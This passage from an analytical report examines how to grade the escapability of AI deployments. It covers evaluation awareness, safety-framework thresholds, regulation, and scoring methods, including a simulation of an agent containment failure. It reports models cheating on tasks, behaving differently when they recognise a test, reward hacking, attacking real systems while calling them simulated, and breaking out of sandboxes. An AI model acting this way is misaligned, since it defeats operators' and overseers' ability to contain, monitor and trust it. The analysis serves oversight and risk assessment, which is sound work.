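A rate measured in a test can also mislead if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour as a result. Anthropic looked for this in an audit of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The Jerusalem Post, describing the same type of tool, notes that a model can recognise a test without showing it in anything it writes.

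cheema's complaint is that Anthropic did not report whether this recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Other research points in both directions. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which recognising a test reduced covert misbehaviour. It contrasts this with 2026 work at Google DeepMind, where Gemini took more unethical actions when it read a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking challenge.

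Claude models show both patterns. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, measured cheating and not escape, and took only a couple of days, so peralice calls it very tentative.

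In Anthropic's replication of the hacking incidents, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they said the environment was simulated. O'Rahilly told WIRED, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, that other experiments also suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it treats a scenario as real. If so, Siren may overstate how often these models would misbehave in real use.

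A model that misbehaves only in apparent simulations can still do real damage, because models can't reliably tell simulations from real systems. Mythos 5, for example, attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. Recognizing a test can also raise or lower a model's rate of misbehavior, so a grader cannot correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin. Graders could at least show how sensitive the model is by running the same scenarios with and without a sentence like peralice's and reporting both rates.

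### When the model is replaced

Even a sound measurement applies to only one model. Misaligned use in Siren fell from 25.8% to 12.7% and then to 1.6% or less over three versions of Mythos. O'Rahilly thinks training on examples of agents respecting limits could be a major reason, although Anthropic has not fully established the cause. An operator that still relied on the first figure would greatly overestimate misaligned use in the latest version.

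The next change to a model could make its behaviour worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only for stopping. The other skipped these exercises. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released this second version and now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. Its tests before release had not shown how severe the problem was.

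An operator should therefore stop relying on a propensity rate whenever the provider changes the model, even if the sandbox and instructions stay the same. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment, which gives its customers a more recent figure, but those tests use Anthropic's prompts and sandboxes. The imagined company could run a small version itself by copying the assistant into an isolated test environment, placing a fake password just outside its permitted folders and giving it a week of ordinary work. If the assistant uses the password, the company learns how it can behave under the company's own instructions, which no published rate measures.

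## What developers' safety frameworks and the law grade

Large developers use safety frameworks to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. These are published policies built around capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such a policy before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Most of the frameworks' thresholds grade a model, and a few grade a company's progress.

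### The thresholds in force in December 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, is the newest on the company's policy page, which was updated on 2 December. It has two thresholds that bear on escape. One, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and "subterfuge". Such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Reliance and access are facts about a deployment, so this threshold comes closer than the others to grading deployments. Anthropic expects it to apply first to AI used inside major AI companies, where the AI could interfere with the training of its successors.

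Anthropic's other threshold, automated research and development, is met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9²). In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress from slowing down.

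This second route grades the company's rate of progress as well as its models. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concluded that this model had not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, because the filing is about the company's direction and the system card is about a single model.

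OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is probably still in force. In August, Constantin reported that the company was replacing it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but no new version appears to have come out by early December. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 17 November 2026) still uses the framework's three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold.

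OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. A company that tripled its speed through automation might cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold, although the two use different baselines.

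Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models", so it too starts from the model. In version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the first misalignment level concerned a model that understood its deployment and could evade basic oversight. Without further safeguards, Google could no longer rule out that such a model would undermine human control. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, the new version combines misalignment and machine-learning research in one risk domain.

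| Framework and threshold | What it grades | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A model together with its access and people's reliance on it | Ability to carry out sabotage with irreversible effects | Anthropic reports on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | The models, or the company's rate of progress | Replacing its researchers, or doubling the pace | Security projects, central logs of AI development, and risk reports with outside review |
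| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | A model | Help equal to an assistant for every researcher | High-standard security controls |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | A model, partly through the company's progress | Superhuman research, or five times the 2024 pace | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | A model | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting important flaws | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
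| Google DeepMind: misalignment and machine-learning research | A model | Reaching a set capability level | Google applies a mitigation plan |

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is also relevant to escape. OpenAI notes that a model with High cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Cybersecurity is also the only category in which reaching High triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, criticises this limitation. Under the table of thresholds, a model that was High only for self-improvement would need better security but not safeguards against its own misbehaviour.

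OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its safety framework before any model reached that level, but it instead set out Astra's safeguards separately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, are Critical for cybersecurity, while only Astra is High for self-improvement.

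### How autonomous replication lost its threshold

All three companies once had a threshold for a model that could copy itself and keep running without its operator, but none now uses replication alone to trigger stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's 2023 policy treated autonomous replication and adaptation as a reason to move to its next safety standard. In October 2024, the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically change the safeguards. The company had concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not justify the higher standard. The 2026 version of the policy lists no separate replication threshold.

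OpenAI (2023) included replication in a category called "model autonomy". A model could be rated Critical if, for example, it could survive and replicate using resources it had acquired itself, or get its own weights past the security then in place. The weights criterion was unusual because it depended on the security around the model, so a model that met it at a company with weak security might not meet it at one with strong security.

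In 2025, OpenAI split the category into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its threat models for replication were not mature enough to track it.

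Google's first framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google dropped this level in version 2.0, from February 2025, which focused instead on misuse and on "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it (Google DeepMind, 2025).

A reasonable argument for these changes is that a model may cause little damage if it only copies itself, and that the serious danger comes from what the copies can do. OpenAI's definition of the replication risk excludes harm that relies on capabilities OpenAI already tracks. The agents in Palisade's tests spread by hacking into servers, so OpenAI could count that danger under cybersecurity.

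The companies moved replication out of their main thresholds in 2024 and 2025, the same period in which AISI's measurements show models improving quickly at the tasks that replication involves. Replication also matters to an operator because more copies make a shutdown harder, regardless of how much damage each copy does. OpenAI tracks only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that left forty harmless copies on rented machines would fall far short of that, but its operator would still have a serious containment problem.

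### From a test score to a threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful when testers have it try. A threshold usually describes a real-world ability, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack, but the evaluation can measure only a substitute, such as performance on a set of hacking exercises. Someone then has to decide whether the scores mean the model has reached the threshold.

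To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers. Each evaluation has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study with outside experts. It considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, so a high score alone does not decide the outcome. The company's leaders make the final decision and can overrule the group.

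Anthropic relies less on fixed scores. Since 2024 it has required an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, because tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or raise needless alarms. Its 2026 recommendations also call for "a strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what makes an argument good. Outsiders can check a fixed score more easily than an argument, but the score may measure the wrong thing.

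OpenAI's breakout tests are much more useful for grading deployments when the model fails than when it succeeds. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best scaffolds available. If even that version can't break out of a badly configured container, a chat window and an always-on assistant built on the same model probably can't either. If it does break out, the result doesn't show whether one of those deployments is riskier than the other.

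When models were weak, developers could rule out whole classes of risk with one test. Under Anthropic's misalignment threshold, a safety argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but later needs evidence about restrictions, monitoring and the model's propensities. Once a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, developers can no longer rule out many attacks on the grounds that the model is too weak, so more depends on the particular deployment.

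### When the test setting is not the deployment

A test can make a model look weaker than it will be in use, because better scaffolds appear after release and customers add tools that the testers did not have. OpenAI therefore treats any single evaluation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also reassesses a model after a significant change in deployment conditions, such as releasing the weights or letting customers train the model further. But OpenAI makes those changes itself. If the imagined company gave its assistant a cloud key, OpenAI would have no obvious reason to rerun its tests, even though the key would greatly expand what the assistant could reach.

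A test can also make a deployment look more dangerous than it is. Removing a model's refusals is a sensible way to find the most it can do, but the released model may refuse most of the same requests, and the deployment may block the rest. To use such a score to grade a deployment, an analyst would have to know which of the test's tools, permissions and attempts are also available in the deployment, which a single pass rate doesn't show.

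The most serious problem is that testing is itself a deployment, separate from the released product. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that broke into Hugging Face, and Constantin adds that the company's new monitoring was not running on the model responsible, because OpenAI had underestimated its capabilities. A model is therefore most dangerous to test before its developer knows how capable it is. A grade based on the released product, with its refusals and monitors, would have missed the riskiest setting in which OpenAI ran the model.

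After the incident, OpenAI began requiring classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token during reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour. The requirement applies to models at or above the level of its Sol models. The classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and they add about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. Developers would then have to defend the safety of the training environment itself.

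### Where deployment facts enter

OpenAI's 2025 framework already contains an outline of a deployment grade. It describes five claims a developer could make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out the necessary work alone.
- It has values that rule out the harm.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and monitoring software would detect and stop it.
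- The system around it gives it no way to act.

For the last claim, OpenAI lists limits on internet access and tools, credentials, system resources, and persistence. These cover three of the five parts of escapability: network access and isolation, credentials and tools, and persistence. Of the other two, OpenAI puts human approval under the claim about oversight and does not mention limits on replication. To check the limits, OpenAI suggests attacking them directly and running "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to defeat a simpler, weaker version of the controls. If the model fails, the real controls will probably hold.

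The five claims are alternatives, and OpenAI calls its examples illustrative. A deployment with broad credentials and an open network could still satisfy the framework if the company's committee accepted the evidence about the model's values. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards are a weak commitment because they do not specify how sure OpenAI must be.

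Security requirements cover other facts about a deployment, mainly who could steal the weights. Anthropic recommends that companies whose models can automate research protect those models to roughly RAND's SL4. For misuse risks, Google's version 3.1 uses a standard called Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals. These levels grade protection against people, so they are less informative about an agent that already has access to the company's systems. Anthropic said in 2025 that its main concern with automated research was sabotage from inside by the AI, which generally does not require stealing the weights.

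Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which gives a fuller picture of how it uses its models. Each report covers all its public models and any internal model that it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. At a minimum, this includes internal models doing large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model meets this standard, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

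Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers internal and external use separately. It concludes that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is less likely to come from customers' use than from Anthropic's own. It has sections on sandboxing during training and testing, on classifiers that block actions in internal use, and on the review a model goes through before staff can deploy it. But the report judges each threat across the whole company, and does not give separate grades to, say, two coding agents with different sets of keys.

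OpenAI has also begun to separate its controls by setting. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment in turn. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if monitoring shows a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

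The 35 seconds are a useful measurement of a deployment, but they cover only the time after somebody gives the order to stop the model. If an alert took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows itself, detection would take about 50 times as long as stopping the model. Deciding to stop it would take additional time.

Outsiders rarely see these internal arrangements. METR reported in June 2026 that it had assessed the agents AI companies use internally.

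### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. It names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists three groups of risk sources: a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its "affordances" and other circumstances. The terms in the last group resemble those Apollo Research uses for whole deployments, and several of the items match the parts of escapability.

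| Part of a deployment | Related items in the Code's list of affordances and other sources |
|---|---|
| Network access and isolation | Inadequate security of the infrastructure |
| Credentials and tools | Access to tools, other AI systems, computing power or physical systems |
| Persistence | None directly |
| Replication | Ability to run at scale or in parallel; vulnerability of the weights to exfiltration |
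| Dependence on people | Level of human oversight |

The list also includes how the developer releases the model, how many people use it, how easily someone could remove its guardrails, and how it interacts with other AI systems. Self-replication is on the separate list of capabilities.

A developer must consider these sources when it identifies and analyses risks, but it does not have to turn them into a score. The Code calls for developers to define risk tiers for deciding whether a model is acceptable. Developers must base these tiers on model capabilities and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A developer could therefore include access and oversight in its tiers, but it could also comply with tiers that describe only the model.

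Under the Code, evaluators should test a model with the scaffolding and tools that people are expected to use with it, and should match the skills of those who might misuse it. The Code's security measures also cover self-exfiltration by a model, and it calls for developers to send the authorities an initial report on a serious breach of this kind within five days.

Legal duties have already changed which risks OpenAI covers. Its 2025 framework has no Tracked Category for loss of control. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers loss of control and explains how the company meets the European code and California's law. OpenAI still describes the 2025 framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

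### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A model evading the control of its developer or user counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

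The law also requires the published framework to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify under the loss-of-control clause. Whether the deception clause would cover it could depend on what the agents did to hide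 their actions and how much the incident changed the estimate of risk.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but shortened the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit could help outsiders see whether a company follows its own rules for internal agents. But all three laws place duties mainly on the developer, and none appears to assign levels to individual deployments.

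The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses warning levels to grade evidence from across the world. A sign of trouble at one laboratory could raise the level for everyone. The levels might help a government decide when to prepare for an emergency, but they would not help a company decide which of its agents to disconnect, since all of them would be under the same warning.

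### For and against grading the model

The main advantage of a model threshold is that one test covers many uses. A developer can test a model before release but cannot inspect every set-up its customers will build, and those set-ups may change daily. A threshold also gives the developer time to prepare, because building strong security can take longer than training the next model. Testing for the most a model can do avoids relying on safeguards that a customer might switch off. This is especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's protections.

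Model thresholds also give developers a clear point at which to act. Under OpenAI's current rules, a model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal deployment, whatever its intended use. If OpenAI had to grade every internal agent separately, teams might argue over whether a small change in permissions mattered.

The argument against these levels is that they don't distinguish between deployments of a model once it has crossed the threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity whether it answers questions in a chat window or controls a company's cloud account. The operator has reason to be careful with both, but can't learn from the level that removing one credential would make the second much easier to contain. A model just below a threshold can also be more dangerous in practice than one above it if its operator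 gives it broad access and doesn't monitor it.

The thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and acknowledged that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". The parts likely to be disputed are forecasts, such as how fast progress would have been without AI. Many facts about a deployment, such as which keys an agent can read, are easier to establish.

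Developers can make a threshold depend on both a model and its setting. Anthropic's misalignment threshold already combines a model's abilities with its access and people's reliance on it, and OpenAI's old criterion for self-exfiltration compared a model with OpenAI's actual security. Neither would cover the imagined company, because each framework binds only the developer that wrote it. The company's assistant could gain a cloud key and a scheduler without crossing any threshold described here, and the company itself would have to notice the change.

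## Combining the parts into one grade

An operator with several agents may want a single grade for each one, for example to decide which to secure first. After rating the five parts of a deployment, the operator can list the ratings separately, take the worst one, add them up with weights, or estimate the probability of each step along an escape route. These methods can rank the same deployments differently.

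### Three deployments of one model

Suppose three teams use the same model:

- A chat assistant answers questions on a website and has no tools.
- A coding agent works in a container with open internet access, which it uses to install software. Its token opens one code repository and expires after an hour, and the team deletes the container after every run.
- A personal agent is always on, with a scheduler and the ability to make payments. It cannot run code, and it reaches the internet only through a few filtered services.

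The table rates how much each part would help an escape, from 1 (very little) to 5 (a great deal). A high rating for dependence on people means the agent needs little help from them. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access and isolation | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Credentials and tools | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Persistence | 1 | 2 | 4 |
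| Replication | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dependence on people | 1 | 2 | 4 |

This table is already a grade of the first kind, a profile. It ranks the chat assistant below the others on every part, and the coding team can see from it that they should start with the network. It does not show which of the two agents could escape more easily.

*AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of agents' actions, reports a combined score and a breakdown by dimension. OWASP's AIVSS reports a single number and makes the breakdown optional, although some of OWASP's advice depends on it. If a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 rises to 7.1 because of the agent around it, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, since patching the flaw would not address the main source of risk. The operator needs the ten separate ratings to know which restriction would help.

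### The worst rating

Grading each deployment by its worst rating gives the coding agent a 5, the personal agent a 4 and the chat assistant a 1. The argument for this rule is that strengths in other areas should not hide a serious weakness.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* tries to combine the rule with an average. Graders score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how many systems it reaches and whether people can undo its actions. The agent is High risk if any dimension scores 3 or if it runs with full autonomy. It is Medium if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and Low otherwise. One worked example is a decision-support tool with an average of only 1.42. It is rated High because it handles regulated data and so scores 3 for data sensitivity.

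As ARC states these rules, the average never changes the result, because it can reach 1.5 only if some dimension scores 2 or 3, which already makes the agent Medium or High. ARC is therefore a worst-rating rule in practice, and its examples show two drawbacks of such rules. First, none of the seven types of agent it rates is Low. Four are High and three are Medium, including a tool that only suggests code to a programmer. Second, one doubtful score can decide the tier. ARC gives its purchasing agent the lowest score for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". Full authority to carry out transactions would score 3 and make the agent High instead of Medium.

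Another problem with the worst-rating rule is that it treats the five parts as alternative routes out, when many escapes need several of them at once. The coding agent gets a 5 for its open network, but to keep running elsewhere it would also need a login that still works. An agent needs only one route out, so graders should apply the rule to routes and grade a deployment by its easiest one.

### Weighted sums

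With equal weights, the averages are 3.6 for the personal agent, 2.8 for the coding agent and 1.0 for the chat assistant, so the two agents swap ranks. They swap back if network access gets more than three-sevenths of the total weight (about 43%) and the other parts share the rest equally. A grader could not determine from incident data whether the right weight is 20% or 50%. Averaging also treats every step on the scale as equal, an assumption that critics object to in CVSS as well.

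Adding up an agent's tools can understate what it is able to do. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a score based on an agent's impact, its autonomy and the tools in its declared toolset, with heavier weights for more dangerous tools. The imagined company would improve its assistant's score by removing the rental program, even though the assistant could still rent machines through its shell.

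A weighted sum also lets good ratings offset a bad one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a risk score must not replace fixed checks for non-negotiable constraints. In its example, a policy forbids sending personal data to an outside address without explicit approval, whatever the score. The score determines only whether an otherwise permitted action needs an extra approval or more logging. An escapability grade could work the same way. Any agent that can issue its own credentials might fail outright, and the weighted sum would rank only the deployments that passed.

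### Probabilities along a route

The fourth method follows one route from start to finish. Suppose the coding agent could escape by starting a copy of itself on an outside machine, and the team estimates these probabilities for each run:

- The agent tries: 0.01.
- It gains control of an outside machine: 0.2.
- It finds a login for the model service that works from there: 0.5.
- Nobody stops it in time: 0.3.

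Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the probability of an escape is their product, 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0003 per run. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 95%.

The personal agent could pay an outside service to continue its work. Suppose its figures are 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0024. The chat assistant would have to persuade a visitor to run its commands, and suppose its figures are 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.000001. The last row of the table below assumes that in a year the chat assistant has a million conversations, the coding agent does 10,000 runs and the personal agent does one run a day.

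| Method | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Personal agent | Most escapable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 4, 4, 3, 4 | Unclear |
| Worst rating | 1 | 5 | 4 | Coding agent |
| Average with equal weights | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | Personal agent |
| Probability per run | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.24% | Personal agent |
| Probability of at least one escape in a year | 63% | 95% | 58% | Coding agent |

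The personal agent is eight times as likely as the coding agent to escape on any one run, but it runs far less often. Over a year, even the chat assistant is more likely to escape than the personal agent. The yearly figure is useful for planning, but it mixes how easily an AI could escape a deployment with how heavily people use that deployment.

A grade that assumes the model will try to escape should also leave out the first probability. This gives 3% per attempt for the coding agent, 24% for the personal agent and 0.01% for the chat assistant. These figures are the closest to what escapability means, and they don't change if the model becomes more or less likely to try.

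Most deployments have more than one escape route. The probability that the AI escapes by any route is at least that of the most likely route and at most the sum for all routes, whether or not the routes are independent. If the coding agent had a second route with a probability of 0.0001 per run, its total would be between 0.0003 and 0.0004.

### One mistake that removes several barriers

A team often estimates the chance that the agent completes each step separately, averaging over the ways the team might have set up the system, and then multiplies the results. This gives the wrong answer if one mistake affects several steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the coding team has accidentally attached an administrator's account to every container. With that account, the agent can always get a machine, find a login and switch off the alarms.

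For the average probabilities of the last three steps to remain 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, they must be 1/9, 4/9 and 2/9 in a correctly configured deployment. The probability of an escape per run becomes

0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 × 4/9 × 2/9) ≈ 0.0011

This is nearly four times the earlier result, although the average for each step is unchanged. The mistake also affects all 10,000 runs alike.

| | All steps and runs independent | One possible shared mistake |
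|---|---|---|
| Probability of an escape per run | 0.03% | 0.11% |
| Average number of escapes in 10,000 runs | 3 | 11 |
| Probability of at least one escape | 95% | 70% |

The last row falls because the escapes are concentrated in misconfigured deployments. A misconfigured deployment would have about 100 escapes in 10,000 runs, while a correctly configured one would have about one. An operator that looked only at the chance of at least one escape would wrongly conclude that the shared mistake had made things safer. In this example the mistake also disables the alarms, so the hundred escapes may go unnoticed.

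Shared causes mattered in the real incidents of 2026. At OpenAI, the same Artifactory service gave agents both a place to exchange messages and a way onto the internet. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that one outside company built.

Raftari proposes scoring six layers of a deployment's defences between 0 and 1 and taking either the lowest score or, if the layers fail roughly independently, the product. Raftari warns that operators must measure correlated failures, because several controls that depend on one service or credential add little protection. Even without correlation, the two rules can rank deployments differently. A deployment with all six layers at 0.8 gets a grade of 0.8 under the lowest-score rule and 0.26 under the product rule. A deployment with five perfect layers and one at 0.5 gets 0.5 under both, so it ranks below the first deployment under the lowest-score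 rule but above it under the product rule.

The product is also appropriate only if the defence fails whenever any one layer fails. If the layers back each other up, an escape requires all six to fail, which would happen about 6 times in 100,000 if each layer independently had a 0.8 chance of holding. A grader therefore has to know how the layers are connected before choosing a formula.

### A simulation of the Hugging Face incident

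Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a probability model based on the attack on Hugging Face. A simulated run ends in an outside incident only if five things happen:

1. The agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score.
2. It gets outside its containment.
3. It obtains credentials or other authority that it can use.
4. It keeps its access long enough to continue.
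5. Monitoring and authorisation checks fail to stop it before it affects an outside system.

The probability of each stage depends on some of seven inputs: the agent's capability, the pressure to score well, the difficulty of the task, and the strength of isolation, credential controls, monitoring and authorisation. For each run, the simulation draws every input at random between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, a curve whose two parameters determine which values are most likely. Capability averages 0.63, a weak control 0.29, and a strong one 0.78 or 0.80. An equation then gives the log-odds of each stage. For the second stage it is

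log-odds of getting out = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × weakness of isolation

where weakness is 1 minus strength. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and higher values to higher probabilities.

Ozer and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs for each of four set-ups.

| Set-up | Runs that ended in an outside incident |
|---|---|
| All controls weak | 2.50% |
| Only isolation strong | 1.87% |
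| Only monitoring strong | 1.09% |
| All four controls strong | 0.30% |

Strengthening all four controls cut incidents by 88%. The researchers tested whether this result depended on the exact values in their equations by changing every coefficient at random by up to 25% in either direction and repeating the comparison 300 times. The set-up with four strong controls had the fewest incidents every time, and the reduction ranged from 74% to 98%.

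Ozer and colleagues say that these percentages are not a forecast. They chose the distributions and coefficients by judgement, and there is no real-world frequency to check them against. Their confidence intervals cover only the randomness of the simulation.

Some of the findings also follow directly from the equations. For an agent of average capability, the equation above gives a 53% chance of getting out when isolation is at its average weak level, 36% at its average strong level, and 29% when isolation is perfect, so better isolation could not have helped much in this model. Monitoring has an advantage over isolation because it affects two of the five stages, while isolation affects only one. The check with altered coefficients was also almost certain to pass, because a 25% change never turns a helpful control into a harmful one.

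The researchers also acknowledge that a single mistake can affect several stages. In their model, only capability and monitoring link several stages, so a misconfiguration that weakened isolation, credentials and monitoring together would link the stages more closely than the equations allow.

The model is more useful as a list of things to measure. Ozer and colleagues suggest replacing their assumptions about individual stages with results from controlled experiments and anonymised incident data. SandboxEscapeBench already measures something close to the second stage, but only for containers with known weaknesses.

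### Comparisons without weights

Some deployments can be compared without weights or probabilities. Suppose an agent in deployment B can reach everything it could reach in deployment A, and all else is equal, including the model, the monitoring and people's ability to stop the agent. Then B is at least as escapable as A, because every route out of A also exists in B.

Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) formalise a similar idea for ordinary software in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*. They define a system's attack surface in terms of the methods, channels and data that attackers can use against it. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, they established that, for the same attacker, a larger attack surface leads to more potential attacks. To turn the surface into a number, they weight each method, channel or data item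 by the damage it could cause divided by the effort an attacker would need, so the result again depends on judgements about weights.

The comparison is about what an AI could do, not how often it would try. Adding a tool can make attempts rarer without removing any escape routes, as the tool for reporting weaknesses did in Siren.

Many pairs of deployments also remain unranked. Only the coding agent has an open network, and only the personal agent has payments and a scheduler. If two deployments had unrelated ratings on five parts and never tied, one would be worse on all five in only 1 of 16 cases (2 × ½⁵). Real ratings often rise together, so the true share of such pairs is probably higher.

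The method works best for comparing a deployment before and after a change. When the imagined company moves its assistant's cloud key to an intermediary that accepts only rental requests, the assistant loses the ability to issue keys and gains no new abilities. It therefore can't escape more easily than before, whatever weights a grader prefers.

### Finding permissions to remove

Removing a permission is safe by this rule, but it may stop the agent from doing its job. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, propose a way for defence and intelligence agencies to find permissions that they can take away without this cost:

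1. Test the AI on questions that resemble its real task.
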